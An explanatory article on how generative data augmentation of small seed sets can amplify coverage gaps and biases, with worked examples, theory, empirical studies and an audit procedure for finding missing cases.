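# How generative data augmentation amplifies gaps and biases in scarce seed data

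## What it means to grow a large dataset from a small one

Generative data augmentation is a method for training a machine-learning model when real examples are scarce. Developers use a generative model to produce artificial examples from the few real ones, then train on both. Suppose a tenants' advice service wants a classifier that picks out text messages from people about to lose their homes. Its staff have labelled 200 messages as urgent or not urgent. A developer gives these to a language model a handful at a time, asks for more like them, and ends up with 20,000 labelled messages. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) describes a real project that uses this method to train a model to find mentions of datasets in research papers. Each prompt to an OpenAI model combined hand-annotated examples with instructions that specified the type of mention,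 the subject area and sometimes details such as year and producer.

The 200 real messages are the seed set. The messages the classifier will sort once it is in use are the target distribution. Everything in the 19,800 generated messages comes from the seeds, from what the language model learned elsewhere, or from chance, and none of these necessarily matches what tenants will send next year.

### From seeds to a trained classifier

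For the advice service the work goes roughly as follows.

1. Staff collect and label the seeds. They also label a separate batch of real messages, which the developer keeps for the final test and never shows to the generator.
2. The developer fits a generator to the seeds, adjusting its parameters until its output resembles them, or puts some of the seeds into a prompt for an existing language model.
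3. The developer samples, running the generator again and again with fresh random choices to get new candidates. It pays to record which seeds went into each one. That record is the candidate's provenance.
4. Each candidate needs a label. Often the developer asks for "an urgent message" and takes the label from the request. A candidate has semantic validity if it really has the property that its label names. A grumble about a noisy neighbour, filed as urgent, does not.
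5. Filters remove bad candidates. The usual ones, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) list them in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, delete near-duplicates, discard text that a reference language model rates as improbable, check the format, and keep only what a judge model scores highly.
6. The developer mixes the survivors with the seeds. Here real messages make up 1% of the mixture and, unless the developer gives them extra weight, have about 1% of the influence on training.
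7. The classifier trains on the mixture.
8. The developer tests it on the real messages set aside at the start, next to a second classifier trained on the seeds alone. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, define success by this comparison: augmentation has worked if it lowers the error on the target distribution.

### The generators

The simplest generator in wide use involves no learning. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed it for data that come as rows of numbers in which one class is rare (the name stands for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). The program takes a real example *a* from the rare class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours *b* in the same class, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

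new example = *a* + λ(*b* − *a*), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

If *a* is a patient aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120, *b* is aged 50 with a pressure of 140, and the random weight λ is 0.3, the new patient is 43 with a pressure of 126. The new point always lies between two old ones, so if the oldest seed patient is 60, every synthetic patient is 60 or younger. The technique has spread widely. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works citing the original paper and estimated, from a random sample of 300 applications, that 37% generate the new points before splitting off the test data. In those studies, some training examples are partly made from test examples, which can inflate the test scores.

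A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into examples, and the discriminator receives both real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each is real. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), who introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved that with unlimited capacity, training has a single optimum, where the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator gives every example a probability of one half. So even a perfect GAN, fitted to a skewed seed set, would reproduce the skew. Real GANs also fall short of this optimum. If the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it can map many different random inputs to the same output, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario". When a generator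 fails to produce some kinds of case that were in its training data, researchers call this mode dropping.

Diffusion models, which developers use mostly for images, learn to remove noise. As the survey *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) explains, training adds random noise to real images step by step until almost nothing else remains, while a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the developer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly to remove it.

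The usual way to generate text data is now few-shot prompting, which means putting a few seeds in a large language model's prompt. Older methods edited the seeds, for instance by swapping words or by translating a sentence into another language and back. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that these methods often produced near-duplicates. A language model can produce text that differs much more from the seeds because it also draws on its training text.

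Where a generator's information comes from matters more than its architecture. SMOTE, or a GAN trained from scratch on the seed data, learns only from data the developer already had, which Kulynych and colleagues call bootstrapped augmentation. In external augmentation, a pretrained language or image model, or a dataset from another institution, brings in outside information.

### Larger, more varied, less representative

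The table gives invented figures for the advice service. Its first four rows divide the messages by who wrote them and how. The last row gives the number of different words in a sample of 1,000, a rough measure of variety.

| | Target distribution | 200 seeds | 20,000 after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant, fluent English | 60% | 75% | 88% |
| Tenant, English as a second language | 25% | 20% | 11% |
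| Tenant, dictated to a phone, with recognition errors | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Friend or relative writing for the tenant | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Different words per 1,000 | 400 | 380 | 430 |

The augmented set is a hundred times larger than the seed set and has a richer vocabulary, but it represents the service's work less accurately. Matching the target distribution would require moving 15% of the seeds to another row, compared with 28% of the augmented set.

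A coverage gap is a kind of case that occurs in the target distribution but is missing or nearly missing from the data. Messages from friends and relatives were a gap from the start. Dictated messages became one during augmentation, although their number rose from 10 to about 200. All 200 derive from the same 10 originals.

Bias here means a systematic difference between the data, or a model trained on them, and either the target distribution or a stated standard of fairness. The seeds over-represent fluent English by 15 percentage points. If the augmented set had kept the share at 75%, it would have inherited the bias at the same size. Instead, the share rose to 88%, so augmentation amplified the excess to 28 points. This distinction helps the developer find the cause, since inherited bias comes from the seeds and any growth comes from something that happened after they were collected.

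The literature does not always separate the two. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, use "bias inheritance" for both. They fine-tuned language models on a mix of real and generated professional biographies, having deliberately prompted for gender bias in most of the generated ones. The models became better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's, a change that an average over everybody could easily have hidden.

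Generated text, too, can be varied without being representative. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small language model generate biographies either by continuing the opening words of a human-written biography or by following three complete ones given as examples in a prompt. At the same randomness setting, both methods produced a vocabulary nearly as varied as that of human authors. But when the researchers used numerical representations of the texts to compare the collections by meaning, the prompted biographies were further from the human ones than the continuations were.

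The same experiments showed amplification. After one round of training on the continued biographies, the model's accuracy at picking the right profession rose only slightly, from 80.05% to 80.79%, while the researchers' index of the gap in recognition between men and women rose from 13.18 to 15.84. The result comes from one corpus and one very small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

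### Four sources of error

The shares in the table could have gone wrong at several points, and the remedy depends on which.

Some of the error comes from gaps in the seed data. None of the 200 messages came from a friend or relative, so a generator trained only on them has no basis for producing one that did. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) discusses Amazon's attempt to rank job applicants with an algorithm trained on past résumés, most of them from men. The algorithm marked down résumés that showed the applicant was a woman. Amazon could in principle have generated more résumés from women, but it would first have had to assume what a promising woman's résumé looks like and how often such women had been unfairly rejected in the past. If those assumptions were wrong, the enlarged dataset could represent the world less accurately than the one Amazon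 collected.

Other errors arise when the generator underrepresents things that the seeds contain. Dictated messages made up 5% of the seeds, but the generator might produce them only 3% of the time, because their garbled phrasing is hard to learn from ten examples. The loss can build up if developers train each new generator on the previous one's output, a process known as model collapse.

A pretrained generator also adds material from its own training. When asked for a message from a desperate tenant, a language model may draw on novels and news stories and write about bailiffs at the door far more often than a missed benefit form. But only outside material can fill a gap in the seeds, so the addition may be exactly what the developer needs. Some of the improvement credited to generation also comes from this outside material. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reviews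 studies in which images from pretrained generators raised a classifier's accuracy, and notes that real images retrieved from the generators' training data did as well or better.

Labelling and filtering add further distortion. A labelling model may mark a second-language message as not urgent because its flat wording seems calm. A filter that removes improbable text will tend to remove dictated messages, because they contain speech-recognition errors that make the text improbable. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidates are dictated, and the filter passes 30% of those and 92% of the rest. About 9 dictated messages and 892 others survive, so the dictated share falls from 3% to 1%. The table shows only the total drop, from 5% to 1%. A developer who sees only the finished dataset cannot tell that the generator and the filter each caused half of that drop.

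### Alignment data

Companies that build language models face the same scarcity when they align them, which means training a model that already writes fluently so that it follows requests and behaves as its developers intend. Alignment needs specialised data, including instructions, demonstrations and preference pairs. An instruction is a request, such as "summarise this letter for a ten-year-old". A demonstration is a request with a good answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one.

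Developers often use preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard method, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, so a quirk in a few thousand labels can affect every answer the model gives.

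People produce this data slowly because somebody has to think of each request and write a good answer, or read two answers closely enough to judge between them. Medical and legal questions require an expert. Reusing existing material helps, but it can limit the range of tasks. Natural Instructions, an early collection that van Duijn and colleagues describe, holds 193,000 worked examples but covers only 61 tasks, because its makers drew on instructions that people had already written for existing datasets. Developers therefore began generating data, as in Self-Instruct, which grew 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions.

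Examples of misuse are scarcer still. *Fence* (2026), a paper on small "guardrail" models that screen a larger model's traffic, identifies the lack of adversarial examples as a main obstacle to training them and describes human annotation at the necessary scale as often infeasible. The paper uses one language model to generate attacks and a second to try to tell them from real ones, because it found no easy way to ensure that generated attacks resemble real traffic in meaning or distribution.

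## Deciding whether generated data can fill the gap

A generator may not be able to supply the examples that a developer lacks. Kulynych and colleagues frame the question in a way that a developer can test. The base data, which for the tenants' advice service are the 200 seed messages, come from a distribution P, and the finished model will face a target distribution Q. If P and Q are the same, the seeds are a small but fair sample of the target. For the advice service they differ, because friends and relatives write 5% of the target messages and none of the seeds.

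The developer then chooses an augmentation source, which is what the generator learns from. The source can be the base data, another institution's dataset, a pretrained model, or explicit knowledge such as a causal model of a disease. Whatever the source, augmentation succeeds if training on base and generated data gives a lower error on Q than training on base data alone.

Generated messages need to reduce the model's error, but they don't need to look realistic. A developer worried about a coverage gap should also measure the error within that gap, since the average error can hide harm to a small group.

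### What the seeds alone can teach

In bootstrapped augmentation, the base data are the only source of information, because the only other input is random numbers. Relatives in one hypothetical city might report a tenant's emergency calmly and in the third person, while those in another write in a panic. The service's 200 seeds include no message from a relative, so they could have come from either city, and a generator trained on them would behave the same way in both. Its output therefore can't help the classifier distinguish the two cities, even if the service samples another million messages.

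A developer could produce the missing messages with a rule that turns "I" into "my mother". But the rule is an outside source of information, and it relies on the assumption that relatives write as tenants do. Cofone and colleagues point out that some assumptions, such as the rules of a game or the law of gravity, are so dependable that a simulation based on them needs almost no collected data. An assumption about how worried relatives write is much less dependable.

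Bootstrapped augmentation can still regularise a model, which means discouraging it from fitting coincidences in its training data. If all three seeds that mention a dog happen to be urgent, a classifier may learn that a mention of a dog signals urgency. A generator that recombines features of many seeds may break up this coincidence, but it may also copy it.

### The theory when P and Q match

In *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023), Zheng, Wu and Li worked out how much generated data can help. They assume that the real training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test cases, so P equals Q, and that the generator learns only from those examples. They also assume that the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) never exceeds a maximum M, and that replacing one training example changes the loss on any case only slightly.

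Their theorem concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and on new cases. A model that has memorised its training data has a large gap, which is what overfitting means. Up to a constant factor, and with high probability,

gap ≤ (generated share of the training data) × M × (distance between generator and target) + remainder.

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the target assign to any event. Generating more examples shrinks the remainder but not the distance, which depends on how well the generator learned from the seeds.

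In this theory, the learning rate is the speed at which the gap closes as the number of real examples, m, grows. Without generation, the standard bound shrinks no faster than about 1/√m. Generation improves the rate only if the generator's distance from the target shrinks faster than that bound. Zheng and colleagues found no improvement in the rate in either of the two settings they checked, a simple one with two bell-shaped clouds of points and a more realistic one with GANs. For GANs, the bound became (log m / m)^¼, which shrinks more slowly. Going from 100 real examples to 10,000 divides 1/√m by 10 but the GAN bound by less than 3. These bounds are upper limits on the gap, and nobody has shown that they are tight, so they do not prove that GANs slow learning down.

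The theory still allows an improvement "at a constant level". Suppose the gap is C/√m, where m is the number of real examples, and generation halves C. With 100 real examples the gap might fall from 30 percentage points to 15, and with 10,000 from 3 points to 1.5. The proportional saving is the same, but it matters far more when data are scarce. In both cases, halving C reduces the gap as much as quadrupling the real data would. These figures are invented because Zheng and colleagues could not derive a simple formula for the size of the improvement.

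A smaller gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new cases also does not necessarily mean a better model. In the two-cloud setting, the classifier is the average of the training points after flipping the sign of one class. If the seeds are evenly split between the classes, adding unlimited points generated around the seeds' own averages does not change the classifier or its loss on new cases. The gap closes because the loss on the training data rises to a more realistic level.

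The theorem covers only the case where P equals Q, so it does not conflict with the two-cities argument. Even in that case, it does not guarantee a lower error. If P and Q differed, a perfect generator would reproduce P, and the distance from Q would remain no matter how many seeds the developer had.

Accuracy can still improve, however, because ordinary training does not extract all the information in the seeds. Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The table gives the test accuracy of one of their classifiers, a ResNet-50, with and without standard edits such as mirroring.

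| Generated images added | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy with edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.85% | 94.69% |
| 300,000 from cDCGAN, an early GAN | 88.59% | 93.86% |
| 300,000 from StyleGAN2-ADA, a stronger GAN | 92.29% | 95.04% |
| 300,000 from EDM, a diffusion model | 95.29% | 96.87% |

The GANs helped a badly overfitted classifier, but made little difference or did harm once the edits had dealt with most of the overfitting. The diffusion model helped in both cases. The edits alone still did more than either GAN, and they take almost no computation. They also add outside knowledge, such as the fact that a mirrored image of a truck still shows a truck.

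The experiment differs considerably from the advice service's problem. Zheng and colleagues used the edits as a stand-in for a larger training set and did not reduce the number of real photographs. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 images may have learned much that one trained on 200 could not.

### Generators against simpler remedies

The evidence for tabular data is less encouraging when seed sets are very small. The obvious alternative to a generator is random oversampling, which repeats the rare examples until they make up a larger share of the training data. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Augmentation to Correct for Data Imbalance* (Wahler, Kaabachi and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of generator with oversampling and SMOTE on clinical datasets of 130 to 2,969 patients, repeating each test over 50 random splits. One generator outperformed training with no augmentation on the smallest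 dataset. None significantly outperformed the better of the two simple methods on any dataset, and in one comparison on colon-cancer patients, plain oversampling outperformed all four.

Manousakas and Aydöre (2023), in *On the Usefulness of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, found much the same on five public datasets. Adding as many generated rows as real ones gave no consistent gain. When they generated only the rare class, to balance the data, the best generator came out ahead on two of four datasets, by margins smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. On a census dataset, for example, it scored 0.812 against 0.809 for SMOTE and 0.802 for the original data. (The score, F1, combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.)

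*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) offers an explanation for the gains that do appear. Suppose 2% of surgical patients develop a complication. A classifier that raises an alarm only when it puts the probability above 50% will raise hardly any. If the developer adds synthetic complications until they make up half the data, every estimated probability rises and more patients exceed the threshold. The developer could also get more alarms without synthetic data, by lowering the threshold to 10%. Hassanat and colleagues prove that if the synthetic cases follow the same distribution as the real rare cases, adding them has the same effect as giving the real ones more weight. If they follow a different distribution, they also distort the probabilities in a way that no uniform correction can undo.

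Hassanat and colleagues then tested 91 oversampling methods on six datasets with three types of classifier. The best method typically beat the best alternative that generates no data (leaving the data unchanged, giving the rare class extra weight or moving the decision threshold) by less than 0.01 in F1, and none of these gains was statistically distinguishable from zero. Five deep generators did no better. The conclusion applies to tabular data with two classes, and they allow that generators might help if they bring in real outside knowledge of the rare class.

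The most ambitious claims for bootstrapped augmentation concern fairness. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* (2022) reports that HealthGen, a generator trained on intensive-care records, could produce patient groups in different proportions from the real ones and make the resulting data fairer. Kulynych and colleagues think such claims probably overstate what regularisation can do where the base data do not cover the target. Changing the proportions can help a group that has few examples in the seed data, but not one that is missing from it.

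Outside information does not guarantee an improvement either. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (2026) cut 13 large health datasets down to 50 or 350 records and enlarged them with seven generators, including three pretrained language models, one of them specialised in medicine. For the best classifier in the study, resampling the real records with replacement worked about as well as any of the generators. A language model trained on a great deal of text about pneumonia may still add little information about how 13 columns of one hospital's records relate to each other.

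### A case where generation worked

The best-known success comes from diagnostic images. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on labelled images, plus unlabelled ones where available. They then generated images of each diagnosis, keeping the real frequencies of the diseases. For the slides and the skin photographs, they could also generate equal numbers for each hospital or demographic group. They trained a classifier on the generated images, usually mixed with real ones, and tested it on real images from places that had supplied no labelled training data.

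| | Extra unlabelled images for the generator | Result in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node slides | 1.8 million, from the training hospitals | Accuracy 48.5% higher than with no augmentation, 3.2% higher than with colour changes alone |
| Chest X-rays | None | Average AUC 5.2% higher, gap between the sexes 44.6% smaller |
| Skin photographs | Images from the United States, Australia and Colombia | Sensitivity to high-risk conditions 63.5% higher (Australia) |

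All the percentages are relative, so a rise in sensitivity from 40% to about 65% would count as a 63.5% increase. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier detects. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it.

The measured benefit of generated data depends heavily on the baseline. On the slides, most of the 48.5% gain disappears when the baseline is a classifier trained with simple colour changes, which mimic the different stains that hospitals use.

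The skin experiment is the clearest case of external augmentation. The labelled photographs all came from the United States, and Ktena and colleagues limited the under-represented sex to at most 100 of them for the 63.5% result. Unlabelled photographs from Australia gave the generator real information about Q. Oversampling narrowed the gap between the sexes only slightly. However, the under-represented sex was over-represented in the Australian test set, so progress on that group counted for more there. None of the rival methods used the unlabelled Australian photographs in any other way, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from generating images and how much from having those photographs.

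Kulynych and colleagues attribute the success to outside information, saying the generators were trained on unlabelled images from the deployment setting. That is true only for the skin photographs. The X-ray generator was trained on the classifier's own dataset, plus some scans the classifier had left out because their labels were uncertain, and the classifier still improved on X-rays from a second source. Ktena and colleagues suggest, from an analysis of the skin models, that generated images make a classifier rely less on cues that hold only in its training data. If so, regularisation can sometimes help in a new setting, when the old and new settings share the features that matter. The training X-rays could not have shown in advance that the two sources shared those features, so finding out required labelled X-rays from the second source.

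### The circular dependency

Developers need labelled examples from Q to check whether generation has lowered the error on Q, but they often turn to generation because they lack those examples. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. A hospital that tests a model on its own held-out patients measures performance on P. If it then sells the model to a hospital with different patients, the improvement may vanish or reverse. Similarly, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that models made fairer on data like their training data did not stay fairer in new settings.

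Inspecting the generated examples more closely does not solve the problem. Hassanat and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations that differ only in one small region, where every label is reversed. If a generator places all its examples in that region, its labels are all right in one population and all wrong in the other. Suppose one real case in 10,000 falls there. The chance that 200 seeds include even one such case is at most 2%, so any check that uses only the seeds and the generated examples will almost always give the same result in both populations. This is a worst case, but it describes a coverage gap fairly well.

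Testing usually needs less data than training. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a project may have hundreds of labelled target examples, which is enough for a test, when training might need thousands. The number needed for a test depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Generation makes most sense in that range. One of their examples is a project that trained an image generator on richer, machine-written captions. The captioning model supplied outside knowledge, and the developers used existing benchmarks of detailed prompts to confirm that the images followed instructions better. If a developer with 300 target examples uses them all as seeds, none are left to test whether the resulting 30,000 examples helped.

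### A procedure, and two projects

1. Describe Q and name the cases on which the current model fails.
2. Set aside real, labelled examples of those cases for testing. If there are too few, collect them before anything else.
3. Ask whether the seeds already cover the failing cases. If they do not, name an outside source that does contain information about them. If there is none, collect.
4. Try the cheap remedies first, including a moved threshold, extra weight, repeated examples and standard edits.
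5. Generate, and keep the result only if it beats the best of those on the test set.

Suppose a water company in Wales sorts customers' emails into leak reports and everything else. It has 6,000 labelled emails in English and 700 in Welsh, and its classifier misses many leaks reported in Welsh. The developer sets aside 400 of the Welsh emails for testing, 100 of them leak reports, and keeps 300 as seeds. The English emails describe the same pipes and streets, and a language model can write Welsh, so together they are a plausible outside source. The existing classifier misses 38 of the 100 test leaks. With a lower threshold and the Welsh seeds repeated, it misses 31. With 5,000 generated Welsh emails based on the English reports, it misses 17 and false alarms are no more common than before, so the company should use the generated emails.

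Suppose a children's clinic wants an app to recognise whooping cough in infants from the sound of their coughing, but its 150 recordings are all from adults. A generator trained on those can only produce more adult coughs. The developer could raise the pitch, but that assumes an infant's cough is just a higher-pitched adult cough, and many infants with the disease never make the whooping sound. A pretrained audio model might produce more realistic infant coughs, but the clinic has no infant recordings to check them against. The clinic fails at step 2, so it should start by recording infants. Once it has a few hundred recordings with laboratory results, it can set most of them aside for testing and consider generation again.

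## Finding what the seed set lacks

The children's clinic knew that it had no recordings of infants. Most gaps are harder to notice because a seed set doesn't show which cases are missing. A case may be missing by chance, because it is rare and the seeds are few, or because the way people collected, filtered or labelled the data excluded it. More seeds from the same source will eventually include the rare cases but never the excluded ones.

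### Missing by chance

Suppose a group makes up a share p of all cases and the developer draws n seeds at random. Each seed falls outside the group with probability 1 − p, so the seed set contains no cases from the group with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Group's share | 50 seeds | 200 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 60% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

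A group with a 1% share is more likely than not to be missing from 50 seeds. For a 95% chance of including at least one example from a group with share p, the developer needs about 3/p seeds, which is 300 for a 1% group. There are usually many rare groups. If twenty separate groups each have a 1% share, a set of 200 seeds will miss two or three of them on average.

The same formula helps to show whether a gap arose by chance. Friends and relatives write 5% of the messages that the tenants' advice service receives, but none of its 200 seeds. Random draws would produce that result about once in 28,000 attempts, so something in the collection process almost certainly excluded those messages. Perhaps staff took the seeds from conversations linked to a tenant's own phone number. The 5% figure must come from a source outside the seeds, such as a call log.

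### Estimating the unseen share

The formula works only for groups that somebody has thought of. For the rest there is an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s:

share of cases of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

The reasoning is to take one seed out of the set and treat it as the next message to arrive. It would be a new kind of message only if no other seed were of its kind, so the fraction of seeds that would be new is the number of one-off kinds divided by n. If staff sort the 200 seeds by housing problem and 14 problems come up exactly once, about 7% of further messages from the same source should be about a problem that the seeds lack. Using the observed frequencies instead would give an estimate of zero because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, they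 assign all the probability to kinds already seen.

The estimate is unreliable when n is small. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers one question fifteen times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. That is close to the 21% assumed as the true value in the example, but one more or one fewer meaning that occurred only once would have given 27% or 13%. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the messages, and it is 100% if every message counts as its own kind.

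Good-Turing cannot detect groups that the collection excluded. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines the unseen share for a random sample from a distribution P, so the estimate applies only to P. If the seeds come only from tenants' own phones, relatives have probability zero under P. With 100,000 such seeds, the estimate could be almost zero even if 5% of the target distribution was missing.

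### Missing by design

The choice of whom to sample can leave cases out of a dataset. A Nikon camera feature for detecting closed eyes classified many East Asian people's open eyes as closed. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) attributes the failure to training data with too few East Asian faces.

Filters can remove rare cases even in projects that set out to find them. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe building Infinity Instruct Subject, a set of about 1.5 million instructions for training language models. They began with about 7 million existing instructions and had a model tag each one with the skills and knowledge it required. Then they deleted every tag that occurred fewer than 100 times as noise. Much of it probably was noise, but if only 80 instructions concerned,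 say, reading tide tables, that tag was deleted too, and the later search for rare skills could not use it.

The choice of annotators matters most for preference data, because each label is somebody's judgement. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the annotators for Anthropic's 2022 preference data all lived in the United States. About 68% were White, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. Whether this counts as a gap depends on whose judgement the labels are meant to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that a pool resembling the system's designers is to be expected if annotators merely stand in for them, but that the pool should represent the community if annotators have authority of their own.

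Testing on held-out seeds reveals none of these omissions. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses generated data to teach a small model what a larger one can do. It assumes that the seeds offer "minimal yet sufficient coverage" of the subject, and diagnoses the small model's weaknesses with questions from a held-out part of them. If the seeds contain no trigonometry, those questions won't test the small model on it.

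### Why multiplying does not help

Suppose two of the advice service's seeds come from lodgers, and the developer generates 100 messages from each. The variety in those 200 messages comes from two real cases and whatever the generator learned about lodgers in training. If both lodgers wrote about rent arrears, rewording their messages won't reveal that other lodgers lose their rooms after a quarrel.

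Survey statisticians have a measure for this problem, the effective sample size. It is the number of independent cases that would give an average as precise as the one from the actual, partly repetitive sample. For groups of m similar cases, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the total number of cases divided by the design effect. When groups are large, even weak similarity reduces it considerably. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* (2026) surveyed 536 people in 12 groups and calculated that they would count as about 373 independent people if ρ were 0.01, but only 100 if it were 0.10.

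In generated data, each seed's descendants form a group, which is one reason to record provenance. With ρ at 0.5, the 200 lodger messages have a design effect of 50.5 and an effective sample size of about 4. Generating 1,000 messages from each seed instead of 100 leaves the effective size at about 4. As the number of descendants grows, the effective size approaches but never exceeds the number of seeds divided by ρ.

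This is a rough guide, because the formula was made for real people. A low ρ shows that the descendants differ from each other, possibly because the generator made things up. The value of the generator's own knowledge has to be measured separately, against real data. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to do this for yes-or-no survey questions. The more a model's simulated answers diverge from people's real ones, the fewer human respondents they are worth, however many answers the model produces.

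Experiments with generators suggest that much of the variety they add lies close to the data the developer already had. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), the generated images that were correct and resembled the real data tended to be easier to classify than real ones, so the classifier learned little from them about hard cases. Generating without seeds can be worse. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model asked to invent sets of everyday concepts unaided relied on common, generic words and covered only 805 different concepts. Modifying existing sets covered more concepts but stayed within the bounds of the original data.

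*Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that generators added more diversity than repeating real records did, and usually led to better classifiers. But the comparison favoured the generators, because the researchers picked the generator and amount of data that worked best for each dataset, then tested repetition at that same amount.

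### An audit, in order

The developer first lists the cases that the finished model will have to handle, using sources other than the seed set, because a list drawn from the seeds would repeat their omissions. For the advice service, useful sources include call logs, complaints, housing statistics and the staff who answer the phone. The choice of categories also matters. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) note in *The Gold in Bias* that the way an evaluator defines subgroups determines which differences become visible.

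The next step is to make a table that counts the seeds for each combination of attributes and label. Checking one attribute at a time can miss combinations with too few records. Asudeh and colleagues examined the sex, age, race and marital status of 6,889 people in a dataset on reoffending. Each value, such as "widowed" or "Hispanic", had at least 10 records, but 65 combinations had fewer than 10, and 19 of those involved only two attributes. The 65 do not include narrower combinations within a group already counted as too small. For example, if there are too few widowed Hispanics, widowed Hispanic women are not counted separately.

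Asudeh and colleagues then tested how such a gap affects a classifier. They removed all Hispanic women from the training data and tested the classifier on 20 Hispanic women. Its accuracy on this group was below 50%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76%. As they put Hispanic women back into the training data, accuracy on the group rose, and the gains slowed at around 40 examples. That fits survey research's rule of thumb of 20 to 50 cases per minor subgroup, but a test on 20 people is too small to establish a threshold. The harm also varies with how much a group differs from everyone else. When they left out two other groups in the same way, accuracy was 39% for one and 59% for the other.

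The table should also include the label, which Asudeh and colleagues leave out of their counts. Their dataset had only two widowed Hispanics, both of whom had offended several times. A model or generator trained on these records could learn that widowed Hispanics always reoffend.

The third step is to look for attributes that predict the label by accident, which are common in small seed sets. Suppose half of the advice service's seeds are urgent, and a word unrelated to urgency appears in five seeds. The probability that all five have the same label is 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. Among 100 such words, about six will look like perfect predictors. Staff can often say whether a link is real. If it isn't, or if nobody knows, the developer should look for counterexamples among real messages before expanding the five messages into five hundred.

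The developer then compares annotators by having several people label the same seeds and checking who disagrees about which cases. Deleting the unreliable annotators can change the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators from human-feedback data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency also leaned in particular directions, so it did not simply average out. The audit should therefore record how the labels change with the choice of annotators.

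Finally, the developer marks every empty or nearly empty cell with a reason. Some cells are empty because the combination cannot occur, and a generator should not fill them. If (1 − p)^n is reasonably large, the case may be missing by chance, and collecting more data in the same way will help. If it is tiny, the developer has to change how the data is collected. If p is unknown, the developer should record that. One new record can fill several cells. After ruling out unrealistic combinations, such as people under 20 who were not single, Asudeh and colleagues' program needed only five types of person to fill every remaining two-attribute gap. *Chameleon* (2024) uses the same kind of audit to choose which groups to generate.

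### Choosing seeds from a larger pool

Sometimes a developer has plenty of raw examples but little money to label them or generate from them. The developer can then choose seeds that cover the range of those examples better than a random draw would.

Du and colleagues used four criteria to pick about 1.2 million seeds from their 7 million instructions:

- **Rare skills:** every instruction with a tag that occurred fewer than 200 times, plus 30% of those with tags that occurred 200 to 500 times.
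- **Hard to learn:** the 50,000 instructions on which a small language model improved least after training.
- **Several skills at once:** instructions with more than four tags.
- **Poorly predicted:** 200,000 instructions on which the untrained model's loss was more than 1.96 standard deviations above average.

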